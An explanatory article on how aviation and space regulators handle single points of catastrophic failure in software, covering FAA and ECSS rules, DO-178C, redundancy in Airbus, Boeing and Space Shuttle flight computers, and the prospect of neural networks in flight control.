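# Single points of catastrophic failure in safety-critical machine learning, compared with conventional software

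## What is a single point of catastrophic failure?

A single point of failure is a part of a system whose failure alone causes the whole system to fail. For example, two lamps in a room might be plugged into the same extension lead. The room stays lit if one bulb burns out, but both lamps go out if the lead fails, and adding a third lamp to the same lead would not help.

In an aircraft the same arrangement can kill. In September 1994 a USAir Boeing 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, and all 132 people aboard died. US investigators concluded that the rudder had most likely swung the opposite way to the pilots' command, after a jam in the one hydraulic valve that controlled it. The valve did have a safeguard, two slides, one inside the other, but when the outer slide jammed the inner one could travel too far and reverse the rudder. The investigators asked for a reliably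 redundant rudder system on future airliners. That recommendation is among those behind the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the current US rule on how manufacturers must assess the systems of large aircraft. (The FAA, the Federal Aviation Administration, certifies aircraft in the United States.)

The part may also be a computer program. Airliners have depended on software for decades, and designers now want some of it to be neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following instructions that people wrote. Designers propose them for flight control, air taxis and collision avoidance. Whether a neural network could become a single point of catastrophic failure depends first on what certifiers count as a failure and how rare they want it to be.

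### Severity and probability

Certification of a large aircraft relies on analyzing failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft, such as wrong steering commands, caused by one or more failures or errors. Early in a design, engineers consider what would happen if each function stopped or misbehaved. They then assign each failure condition to one of five severity classes, which determines how often it may occur. The classes and numbers below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way of complying with the rule.

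| Class | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
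| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

A condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing normally counts as catastrophic, regardless of how many deaths are likely. The probability limits are order-of-magnitude figures. The FAA allows a tolerance of a factor of three for the two rarest categories, because component failure rates are seldom known precisely enough to justify a tighter one.

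A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight hours. A condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion flight hours would have about a 9 percent chance of occurring at least once in the life of that fleet. This fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the condition ever to occur on any aircraft of the type.

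The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes. Because adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the value because aircraft designed to meet it, along with the rest of the guidance, have proved acceptably safe in service.

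### The single-failure rule

Under section 25.1309(b)(1), in the version in force since September 2024, each catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and "must not result from a single failure". To meet the second requirement, designers must assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability" in the FAA's words, and the aircraft must survive.

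The principle that no foreseeable single failure should be catastrophic is older than the billion-hour target. Because of it, the Concorde standard set no figure for an individual catastrophic condition. When British regulators later introduced 10⁻⁹, they did not apply it to single failures. Keeping the two requirements separate makes sense because an estimate of 10⁻⁹ for one part rests on assumptions about wear, manufacture and maintenance, and no one could observe the part for long enough to check them. A second, independent part gives some protection if those assumptions are wrong.

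Paragraph (b) excludes some hazards that other regulations cover, such as an engine rotor bursting through its casing. Designers may also exclude a failure so implausible that any experienced engineer would agree it will not happen, but they must justify this with physics and judgment, because the FAA forbids probabilistic arguments for it.

The definition of "single failure" matters more than any of these exceptions. It covers any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent, so if two parts could fail for the same reason, their failures count as one.

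### A small fault tree

Engineers use a fault tree to check a design against both parts. They start with the failure condition at the top and work down to the combinations of simpler events that would cause it. The tree has an OR where any one of several events is enough, and an AND where all of them have to happen.

Suppose that losing a certain flight control function is catastrophic, and that two channels (complete sets of sensors, computer and output) can each perform it alone. Each fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour. For a one-hour flight that begins with both working, and provided that they fail independently, the chance of losing both is

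10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

That is ten times better than the target, and no single failure is fatal. Now suppose that both channels draw current from one power supply, which fails with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The function disappears if the supply fails OR if both channels fail:

10⁻⁷ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁷.

The design now misses the target by a factor of a hundred, even though the supply is a hundred times more reliable than either channel. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared part, and improving the channels would barely change the total. The supply also breaks the single-failure rule, and making it more reliable cannot cure that:

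| Design | Chance of losing the function in one hour | 10⁻⁹ target | Single-failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, nothing shared | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Met | Met |
| One shared supply, failing at 10⁻⁷ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁷ | Missed | Broken |
| One shared supply, failing at 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Met | Broken |
| A separate supply for each channel, each failing at 10⁻⁷ | 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Met | Met |

Analysts use the term minimal cut set for a group of events that is just enough to cause the top event. The shared design has two: the failure of both channels, and the failure of the supply by itself. A single point of failure is a cut set with one member.

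All of this depends on failures being independent, which is easier to assume than to establish. Besides lost power, the FAA's list of possible common causes includes local fires, leaking fluids and sensors that feed several systems.

Undetected, or latent, failures also undermine redundancy. If the second channel is a standby that nobody tests for 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed by the end of that time is about 10⁻⁵ × 1,000, or 10⁻², and the chance of losing the function in the next hour has risen from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷. The crew would have to check the standby every ten hours to bring the worst case down to 10⁻⁹. Latent failures were the main reason for the 2024 revision of the rule. For pairs of failures that together are catastrophic, manufacturers must now also keep the chance of the latent one below 1 in 1,000.

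### Loss of function and wrong output

So far, a failed channel has meant one that stops sending commands, but a channel can also fail by sending wrong ones. The FAA counts both as failures, and a safety assessment has to treat them as separate conditions because their severity can differ greatly. For example, pilots know when they have lost an altitude display, but a display that reads a thousand feet too high without warning can lead them to fly into a hillside.

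For software, the distinction can be finer. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) uses an established checklist of five deviations: an output never comes, comes unrequested, comes too early, comes too late, or has the wrong value.

Protection against silence conflicts with protection against wrong values. Suppose the same two channels have independent power, and a comparator, assumed to be perfect, switches the function off whenever they disagree. A wrong command now gets through only if both channels go wrong in the same way at the same time, which is very unlikely as long as they are independent. But a fault in either channel now shuts the function down, so the chance of losing it rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That would be acceptable for an autopilot that can hand control to an alert pilot, but far too high for a function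 that the aircraft cannot fly without. Such a function needs a third channel, or a backup that takes over after the channels disagree.

The comparator also can't detect an error that both channels share. If both run the same program and the program contains a mistake, they will compute the same wrong command from the same inputs, and the comparator will not trip.

### Wear-out and design error

A mistake in a program differs from a hardware fault. Hardware wears, cracks, corrodes and overheats, and individual units fail at different times. An engineer can estimate the failure rate of a type of pump by running a thousand of them and counting how many stop. Two pumps will rarely fail in the same hour unless something outside them causes it.

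A design error is a mistake in the specification, code, data or training that is present in every copy from the first day rather than developing through wear. It does no harm until the aircraft meets the conditions that trigger it, and then every copy that meets those conditions goes wrong. How often this happens depends on the route, the weather and the inputs as much as on the program, so the error has no natural failure rate as a pump does. One can still ask how often a program misbehaves in a given kind of use, but the answer may change when the use changes.

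A design error common to both channels occupies the same place in the fault tree as the shared power supply did, but no one knows what probability to assign it. Commenting on a European proposal about assurance levels, Syiad Al-Duri noted that an error in identical redundant systems can produce a catastrophic condition "without any failure". The exchange appears in *Comment-Response Document 2016-07*, published in 2017 by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the European counterpart of the FAA.

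Engineers can establish that simple equipment has no remaining errors by testing every state it can be in. Complex systems have too many states for that, and often nobody can list them all. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with enough evidence to justify confidence that the work has succeeded.

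The amount of work required depends on how much harm the function could do. Level A applies to catastrophic failure conditions, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor and E to those with no safety effect. The safety team first assigns a level to each function, then to each item that implements it. An item is a piece of hardware or software with clear boundaries. For software, the level determines which objectives of DO-178C, the industry's software standard, the developer has to meet.

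Level A describes how people built and checked the software. It does not mean that anyone has measured a failure rate below one in a billion hours. No side in the 2017 exchange disputed this, but they disagreed about how to describe the role of levels. EASA argued that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. Airbus objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective at all, and Boeing worried that readers would infer a link between a level and the probability of failure. EASA held to its view of the principle but withdrew the disputed text as too controversial for a routine update.

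### One item at level A

An airliner carries several computers to control its rudder and elevators because the processor or power supply in any one of them might fail. But the computers may all run the same program, in which case they all depend on a single software design.

Read strictly, the FAA's definition of a single failure would cover an error shared by copies of one program, since such copies are the clearest case of things that fail together. However, according to a note in the FAA's definitions, errors may cause failures "but are not considered to be failures". Applicants must still assess design errors that could disable several channels at once. For complex software, though, the accepted way to address these errors is development assurance, and a second program written differently is one option among several. So one item of level A software may be allowed to perform, on its own,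 a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

The industry's method for assigning levels groups the functions or items whose errors would together cause a failure condition into a "functional failure set". *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), slides from an FAA conference held while the method was under revision, already allowed for a set with a single member. If a set has several independent members, the developer may give some of them a lower level. Fenn and colleagues explain that a typical split puts a simple monitor at level A and the complicated function it watches at level C. If a set has only one item, that item inherits all the safety requirements of its function.

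That method is part of a recommended practice called ARP4754. The current edition is SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from the engineering-tools vendor Jama Software, this edition keeps the general principles for assigning levels but moves the detailed procedure to ARP4761A, a companion document on safety assessment. The FAA's formal recognition, given in its *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), still applies to the 2010 edition.

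A manufacturer may be allowed to rely on a single program if it can persuade the certifying authority, though many choose dissimilar programs anyway. The permission rests entirely on trust in the process that produced the code. If engineers could develop a neural network with the same justified confidence, the same reasoning would allow the network to stand alone too. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues saw no agreed way to demonstrate such confidence, and they thought a lone learned component was unlikely to be acceptable for anything beyond minimal safety requirements.

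### What a neural network is, and what surrounds it

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula containing adjustable numbers called weights. It is made of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The units form layers, each feeding the next, and a network that processes images may have millions of weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. In supervised learning, the usual method for the systems discussed here, they collect examples with known answers, such as runway photographs labelled with the camera's true distance from the centre line. The weights start out random. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, calculates which small change to each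 weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The engineers then freeze the weights, after which the network is a fixed program that computes the same formula on every flight.

On an aircraft, the network is one stage in a chain. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical example for the FAA, assigned level A only for research. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway after touchdown. Conventional software simplifies the images (pre-processing) before they reach the network. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and the flight management system and autopilot use these estimates to steer. Many designs add post-processing between the network and the flight management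 system, to convert the raw output into usable units or discard impossible values. A dead camera or a failed autopilot computer goes into the fault tree with a failure rate, as usual. If the network places the centre line two metres too far to the left while every part has power and works as built, that is a design error.

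## How did aviation come to rely on software?

Regulators gradually came to allow conventional software to do work in which a design error could destroy an aircraft. Early digital equipment on airliners mostly advised the crew, for example by calculating the aircraft's position, and a pilot who distrusted it could check another instrument. Computers then took over control surfaces that an aircraft can land without, and later the ones it needs to fly.

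### From flaps to full control

On a traditional airliner, cables, rods and pulleys carry the pilot's movements to hydraulic actuators, which move the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire replaces these mechanical links with electrical signals. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) identifies Concorde as the first civil aircraft to have it. Concorde's system was analogue, so electrical circuits rather than software turned stick movements into surface movements, and it had a mechanical backup for pitch, roll and yaw.

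Digital control of wing surfaces arrived around 1980 with the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, but only for the secondary surfaces (slats, flaps and spoilers). Boeing kept mechanical linkages for the primary controls, according to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995). A crew can manage without the secondary surfaces, though with extra work, so designers could let a system switch itself off if it might be faulty. But they had to keep it from moving a surface without a command. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that a runaway of these surfaces generally counts as catastrophic.

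Computers controlled all the flight surfaces of the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988. The system therefore could not simply shut down when it detected a fault. It had to stay available in all circumstances and never send a wrong command.

Airlines wanted fly-by-wire because wires weigh less than cables and need less maintenance. Software could also do things that cables cannot. When an A320 pilot pulls the sidestick, it commands a load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls up), and the computers work out how to move the control surfaces and keep the aircraft from exceeding 2.5 g. Boeing could make the 777's control surfaces smaller because the control laws react much faster than an alert pilot (Bartley, 2001, *Boeing B-777*). The aircraft's shape therefore depended partly on its software. When the 777 entered service in 1995, it carried more than 4 million lines of code in 150 computers.

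### The DO-178 standard

Certifiers needed a basis for accepting such programs without knowing their failure rates. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, provided one in parallel documents, DO-178 and ED-12 respectively. Rapita Systems' *The Evolution of DO 178 and ED-12 Standards* (2026) dates both to 1982, but RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates DO-178 to 1981.

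The first edition of DO-178 prescribed documents and tests. In DO-178A, published in 1985, the work required depended on how critical the software was. Airbus developed the A320's flight control programs to its strictest level, then called level 1. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite, according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*. It replaced many of the prescribed documents and tests with objectives. Developers carry out activities to meet each objective and keep records to show a certifier that they have met it.

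DO-178C followed in December 2011. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* describes modest changes to the core document and four new companion documents, which cover the tools developers use, model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about programs). The FAA's *AC 20-115D* explains how developers may still use existing DO-178B processes for new software, and how they should modify software that the agency approved under any earlier edition.

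### One requirement from system to test

A simplified, invented example shows the chain of evidence. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown to reduce lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. If they rise in flight at low height, the aircraft may drop to the ground.

The system requirement is that the spoilers extend on landing and never in the air. The developer turns this into a high-level software requirement: command the spoilers to extend within 0.2 seconds when the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning above a set speed. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code without further decisions. One might be to read the gear switch every 40 milliseconds and treat the gear as loaded after three readings in a row agree. The decision in the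 code is then short:

extend if armed AND (weight on wheels OR wheels spinning)

Reviewers compare each stage with the one above it, and at level A someone other than the author must do many of these checks. The developer also keeps trace links in both directions between requirements and code, which reveal any requirement that was never implemented and any code that no requirement calls for. Goodloe adds in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that developers usually forbid some ordinary programming techniques, such as allocating memory while the program runs, because they make the program's use of time and memory hard to bound.

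Testers write their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the programmer had done, including the mistakes. The tests cover ordinary landings, values just above and below the wheel-speed limit, and faults such as a flickering gear switch.

Airbus shortened this chain on the A320. Its engineers drew the control laws in a graphical language with formally defined symbols. Most of the software specification was a copy of those drawings, so there was one less step at which the design could be mistranslated. The programs ran their tasks in a fixed order, and only the clock could interrupt them, so engineers could compare each task's longest possible running time with the time allotted to it. Besides testing the code, Airbus connected real flight computers to an "iron bird", a full-scale replica of the aircraft's hydraulics, electrics and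 control actuators, and then flew the aircraft. Briere and colleagues considered flight testing indispensable because simulators could not yet replace it for judging how an aircraft handles.

### What structural coverage reveals

Once the tests pass, the developer measures how much of the code they exercised, which is called structural coverage. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

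The spoiler decision has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in weight on wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in wheel spin. The outcome changes within each pair. A decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations but needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests, as the tool vendor LDRA explains, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

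Suppose a programmer added "OR test switch on" inside the brackets while debugging and forgot to remove it. All four tests still pass, because they were written from the requirements, which never mention the switch, so none of them turns it on. Statement coverage is complete because the line has run, and decision coverage is complete because the decision has come out both true and false. MC/DC exposes the leftover condition because no pair of tests shows the switch changing the result. The developer must then find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code should be removed.

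MC/DC has limits even on this one line. If the programmer had written the decision to extend the spoilers when *exactly one* of weight and wheel spin is present, all four tests would pass with full coverage, but the spoilers would stay down on an ordinary landing, when both are present. A requirements-based test of an ordinary landing would catch that error, but no coverage measure would catch a wrong requirement. On a flooded runway, a lightly loaded aircraft might skim along with its wheels barely turning, and a program that met its specification would keep the spoilers down.

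Even so, many developers thought the criterion was difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant, according to an industry survey cited in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*.

### How Airbus and Boeing avoided relying on one program

Neither Airbus nor Boeing let the whole aircraft depend on one computer running one program. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) compares the A320 and the 777. The table combines that comparison with the manufacturers' own descriptions.

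| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Main computers | Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) | Three primary flight computers of the same design |
| Inside each computer | A command channel and a monitor channel | Three "lanes", each able to do the whole calculation |
| Processors | Motorola 68010 in the ELACs, Intel 80186 in the SECs | Intel 80486, Motorola 68040 and AMD 29050, one per lane |
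| Software | Four different packages | Ada in every lane, through different compilers |
| What stayed common | Hardware design of the two channels in a computer; air data and inertial sensors | Calculations, programming language and computer design |
| If the main computers fail | Mechanical control of the rudder and horizontal stabilizer | Direct electrical control, plus cables to two spoiler panels and a mechanical stabilizer control |

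In an A320 computer, the command channel moves the surface while the monitor channel independently calculates what the command should be. If the two differ by more than a threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and the next in line takes over. One working computer is enough to fly the aircraft. The threshold and delay are a compromise, because limits that are too tight will shut down healthy computers over small sensor differences, while looser ones will let a wrong command reach the surface before anything stops it.

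The command and monitor programs differ so that one coding mistake is less likely to affect both and move a control surface the wrong way. The ELAC and SEC programs differ to keep one mistake from shutting down every computer. They also come from different manufacturers and follow different functional specifications, and the SEC does a simpler job, without the full set of flight envelope protections. According to Briere and colleagues, Airbus still made the software in the best possible way and treated this variety as an additional precaution.

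Traverse and colleagues describe two in-service cases in which having different types of computer kept an Airbus's electrical controls working. On an A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature stopped both elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), because a batch had a component with too narrow an operating range. The spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) took over. On an A340, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers, but the secondary computers, which were built differently, remained available. Both cases began with hardware, so they are good evidence for using different electronics but little evidence about whether different programs would have caught a programming error.

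It has also become harder to ensure that separate teams use different electronics. As the number of component suppliers fell, two teams choosing parts independently became more likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore had its teams coordinate their choices so that they would use different parts.

Boeing relied more on voting. Each 777 flight computer has three lanes that all calculate the commands, but only one sends them, and any two lanes can mark the third as failed. The three computers then exchange results, and each passes on the middle value. If they calculate rudder angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, the rudder gets 2.1, but if all three make the same error and calculate 9.0, the rudder gets 9.0.

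Sources disagree about how different the 777's programs are. Ashmore and colleagues report that separate teams developed the software for each lane, all in the Ada language. Newsgroup posts from engineers in the industry suggest something closer to one program. Pilgrim, of BAE Systems, recalled that an original plan for three languages gave way to a subset of Ada on three kinds of processor. Palin described Ada software built for those processors with different compilers (the tools that translate a program into a processor's own instructions). On either account, most of the variety is in the processors and compilers. This variety protects against a faulty processor design or a compiler bug, but much less against a mistake in the requirements.

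Boeing doubted that separate teams would help because, during the 7J7, an earlier airliner project that it never completed, the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. The 777 can therefore bypass its digital computers. Four mainly analogue units drive the actuators, and in direct mode they do not use the flight computers' commands.

### The patterns in ARP4754

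By the mid-1990s the industry had written such arrangements into its recommended practice for aircraft systems. Fenn and colleagues list the five patterns in the original ARP4754 of 1996:

- partitioned design, in which barriers keep an error in one part from spreading to others;
- dissimilar, independent designs implementing an aircraft-level function;
- dissimilar designs implementing an aircraft-level function, without the claim of independence;
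- active-monitor parallel design, in which one part does the work and another checks it;
- backup parallel design, in which a second part takes over when the first fails.

Real aircraft combine different kinds of redundancy. The A320's command and monitor channels form an active-monitor pair, and its mechanical controls are a backup. The 777's lanes are dissimilar, but their shared calculations make it hard to claim that they are fully independent.

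DO-178C accepts dissimilar programs, which are written differently to do the same job, as extra protection. It also warns that work done before the programs diverge, such as writing their requirements, can introduce the same error into all of them. Developers usually cannot measure how much protection dissimilarity adds, so they still rely mainly on the development process.

### Does following the process show that software is safe?

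Defenders of the process cite its safety record. By 2006 Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours, and Traverse and colleagues concluded that experience had shown the system to be safe "with margins". Goodloe, of NASA, credits established design and development practices with making air transport extraordinarily safe. When critics questioned the 777 in 1995, Anthony Broderick of the FAA answered that testing had shown it to be "the finest, most reliable, safest airplane ever delivered".

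Critics reply that meeting even level A is only evidence of the work people did, while the safety target is about how often the product fails. Two teams can meet the same DO-178 objectives and leave different numbers of errors in their software. Testing does not solve this problem. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, told The Seattle Times that as systems grow more complex, testers cover a shrinking fraction of their possible states. Bev Littlewood, who directed the Centre for Software Reliability in London, warned that even a small change to software could have catastrophic effects.

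Littlewood's warning mattered because the 777's software was changing late. Boeing had agreed to begin flight tests with finished flight control computers, but in March 1993 it told the FAA it would have to use unfinished ones, which pushed time-consuming verification towards the end of the project. The FAA accepted the change. The final version of the main flight control software arrived in April 1995, 11 months late and four weeks before the first delivery. The agency's specialists said the changes were reasonable and largely followed established procedure, though one, Jim Treacy, complained, "Everything else can move but the certification date."

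The service record is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works, but this includes redundant computers, mechanical backups, flight tests and trained pilots as well as DO-178. Nobody has flown a comparable fleet without DO-178, so the record cannot show how much of the safety comes from it. Forty million hours are also too few to check the billion-hour target. A catastrophic condition ten times more frequent than the rules allow would still have about a two-thirds chance of never appearing in that time. The critics are right that following the process does not measure reliability, but they have not shown that the process fails to produce it.

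One response has been to ask applicants to argue that a system has the qualities the process is meant to secure. In the second half of the 2010s, a group of specialists from regulators, NASA and industry worked out three such qualities, called the Overarching Properties. *Intent* means that the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want. *Correctness* means that the implementation does what the definition requires in foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

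In the spoiler example, the flooded runway is a problem of intent, the "exactly one" mistake is a problem of correctness, and the forgotten test switch is a problem of innocuity. An applicant could use DO-178C evidence for all three, or other evidence if it makes a better case. This allows techniques that were not foreseen when DO-178C was written, but it relies more on the certifier's judgment, because even a convincing argument for the three properties does not give a failure rate.

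## How did space, road and rail engineers treat software?

Like aircraft designers, the engineers who build spacecraft, cars and trains had to trust programs whose failure rates nobody could measure. They arrived at different rules, largely because their vehicles differ in what they can do after something goes wrong. Some vehicles have a safe state, such as standing still, in which the system can stop working without hurting anyone.

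### Crewed and uncrewed spacecraft

The worst outcome for a crewed spacecraft is the death of its crew. During quiet periods in orbit, the crew may have hours to deal with a failed computer, but during launch and re-entry the vehicle needs continuous control and has no safe state.

NASA requires crewed systems to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe. *HR-31*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, applies this rule as strictly to software as to hardware: "The difference between software and hardware is moot". Extra copies of a program do not satisfy the rule, because every copy has the same errors.

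NASA is stricter here than the FAA, which may let one level A program perform a critical function alone. A NASA project must treat the simultaneous failure of all copies of a program as credible and choose a response for each catastrophic hazard that could follow. NASA prefers a design that stays safe despite the failure, for example because different software takes over or the crew can bypass the program. The next best option is to recover before the harm occurs, perhaps by restarting the computer. If neither is practical, the project must apply for a variance, which is formal permission to deviate from the rule, and justify it for that particular hazard.

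The choice of recovery method depends heavily on the time between the failure and its effect. NASA's training slides (2022) mention restarting a computer or sending up new software as options for quiet periods. In what the handbook calls "blackout zones", there is no time for either. Manual control is an independent backup only if the pilot's stick commands bypass the faulty program.

Like aviation's single-failure rule, the tolerance rule stops designers from claiming that a component is too reliable to fail, as Hodson, Loveless and colleagues explain in *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024). NASA sets a separate reliability requirement. Designers may not count the launch escape system towards failure tolerance, because it is for emergencies. The main exemptions are for parts that engineers cannot sensibly duplicate, such as the primary structure and pressure vessel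 walls, which they must build with approved safety margins.

The safety standard of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2017) requires that no single failure or operator error have critical or catastrophic consequences, and that no combination of two independent failures or operator errors have catastrophic consequences. Failures with a common cause count as a single failure.

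Uncrewed missions can accept more single points of failure than crewed ones because usually only the spacecraft is lost if they fail. NASA (2024) sorts its robotic missions into four risk classes, from A, for the highest priorities, to D. Its definition of a single point failure includes software and people. Class A projects must address every critical item whose failure would defeat the mission's objectives. Class D projects need fault tolerance only where a failure could injure people or cause collateral damage, so a cheap science satellite may fly with one computer and no spare. A second computer would add mass, cost and complexity, and the money might do more good in another mission.

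Even an expensive mission may have no practical way to avoid single points of failure. NASA's engineers counted 344 on the James Webb Space Telescope, most of them in the mechanisms that unfolded it after launch. Uncrewed spacecraft can often enter a safe state, in which they point their solar panels at the Sun, shut down everything inessential and wait for instructions. This option isn't available to astronauts during re-entry or to a rocket during launch. A software error destroyed the Ariane 501 rocket in 1996, but it was carrying satellites and no people.

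Hodson and colleagues warn that designers sometimes reuse an uncrewed vehicle's approach for a crewed one without showing that it controls the additional hazards. They also criticise analyses that consider only the loss of a function and overlook its activation at the wrong time, since a parachute that opens during launch can be as deadly as one that never opens.

### The Shuttle's fifth computer

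The Space Shuttle carried five identical general-purpose computers. During launch and re-entry, when the crew might have less than a second to recover from a fault, four of them read the same sensors, ran the same primary software and compared their outputs. If one computer failed, the other three could outvote it. The original plan gave the fifth computer only tasks the crew could do without.

While NASA was preparing the Shuttle's first gliding and landing tests in the 1970s, an expert panel objected to the complicated scheme that kept the four computers in step and to the lack of any direct manual control, according to Chevers in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*. Apollo had also used a digital computer, but its astronauts could fall back on analogue flight control or fire the thrusters directly. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* adds the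 concern that a generic software error could affect all four computers.

Terry Humphrey and Charles Price describe three remedies that NASA considered, in a companion paper to the one by Chevers. Adding more checks to the primary software seemed pointless, because its designers were already using every practical check. A complete second version by an isolated team would have cost too much and duplicated functions that a backup did not need. NASA chose a smaller program, the backup flight system, which a different contractor wrote in a different place. It ran in the fifth computer and could bring the Shuttle to a safe orbit or a landing.

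The backup's designers took care that it could not harm what it protected. It monitored the primary system's sensor traffic to track the vehicle's state continuously, but sent no software-generated data back. It voted on the few values it received from the four primary computers, checked that they were reasonable and rejected data that arrived outside the expected time. It took control only when the crew engaged it by hand. The crew therefore had to recognise the failure and act quickly enough, tasks that an automatic backup would have had to perform itself.

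NASA ran different programs on the Shuttle's identical computers, while Boeing ran largely the same calculations on three kinds of processor in the 777. The Shuttle was better protected against a programming mistake, but a hardware design flaw could have disabled all five of its computers.

The two programs were also not fully independent, even though separate teams wrote them. To save money, the backup's developers reused test data from the primary system. In one test case, the two programs agreed closely and both were wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but it led the backup's developers to do more checks of their own.

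Keeping the backup software simple was also difficult. The version for the landing tests had about 12,000 words of code, and its developers could test it very thoroughly. The orbital version grew to almost 100,000 words because it had to navigate, guide the vehicle through launch and re-entry, and handle aborted launches. It was still only about a quarter the size of the primary software, which had more than 400,000 words. Humphrey and Price estimated that testing every combination of branches in the primary software would take more than 10,000 years of computing.

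On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch into orbit, the crew and technicians could not initialise the backup software because of a timing error in the primary system. Jack Garman of NASA wrote, in an account reproduced by the NASA Office of Logic Design, that there was no way to initialise the backup properly with the primary software already running. The problem delayed the launch by two days, although Chevers reports that later analysis showed the Shuttle could have flown safely on the original date.

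NASA had planned to remove the backup after the first orbital flights, but kept it because reports of errors in the primary software were declining only gradually, and each round of changes brought more. The Shuttle flew 135 missions, the last in 2011, and no crew ever had to engage the backup in flight. The primary software was therefore good enough for those flights, but we can't tell from them whether the backup would have saved one.

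### How space agencies grade software

NASA classifies software mainly by its purpose. Class A covers crewed spaceflight, and class B covers uncrewed spacecraft and large aeronautical vehicles. Later classes cover mission support and research software, ending with class F for office computing. NASA decides separately whether a program is safety-critical.

European projects start with the worst effect that a function could have and then consider whether something else could prevent it. The current scheme comes from the software assurance standard of ECSS (2025):

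| Worst effect of the function | Software with no backup | Software with an accepted backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B |
| Critical | B | C |
| Major | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | D |

The backup may be hardware, another program or a procedure for the operators. It must have enough time to act, and the developer must show that it works in all conditions other than its own failure. If the backup is a program, it takes the higher category, so for a catastrophic function the backup must reach category A while the main program can drop to B. One difference between the categories is that A to C require formal unit testing and D does not.

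The European safety standard also forbids developers to use the probability of a software failure when they assign a category, even if they estimate that the program will fail only once in a billion hours.

Category A covers software that is the only means of performing a function whose failure would be catastrophic. This appears to be an exception to the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, and aviation makes the same allowance at level A.

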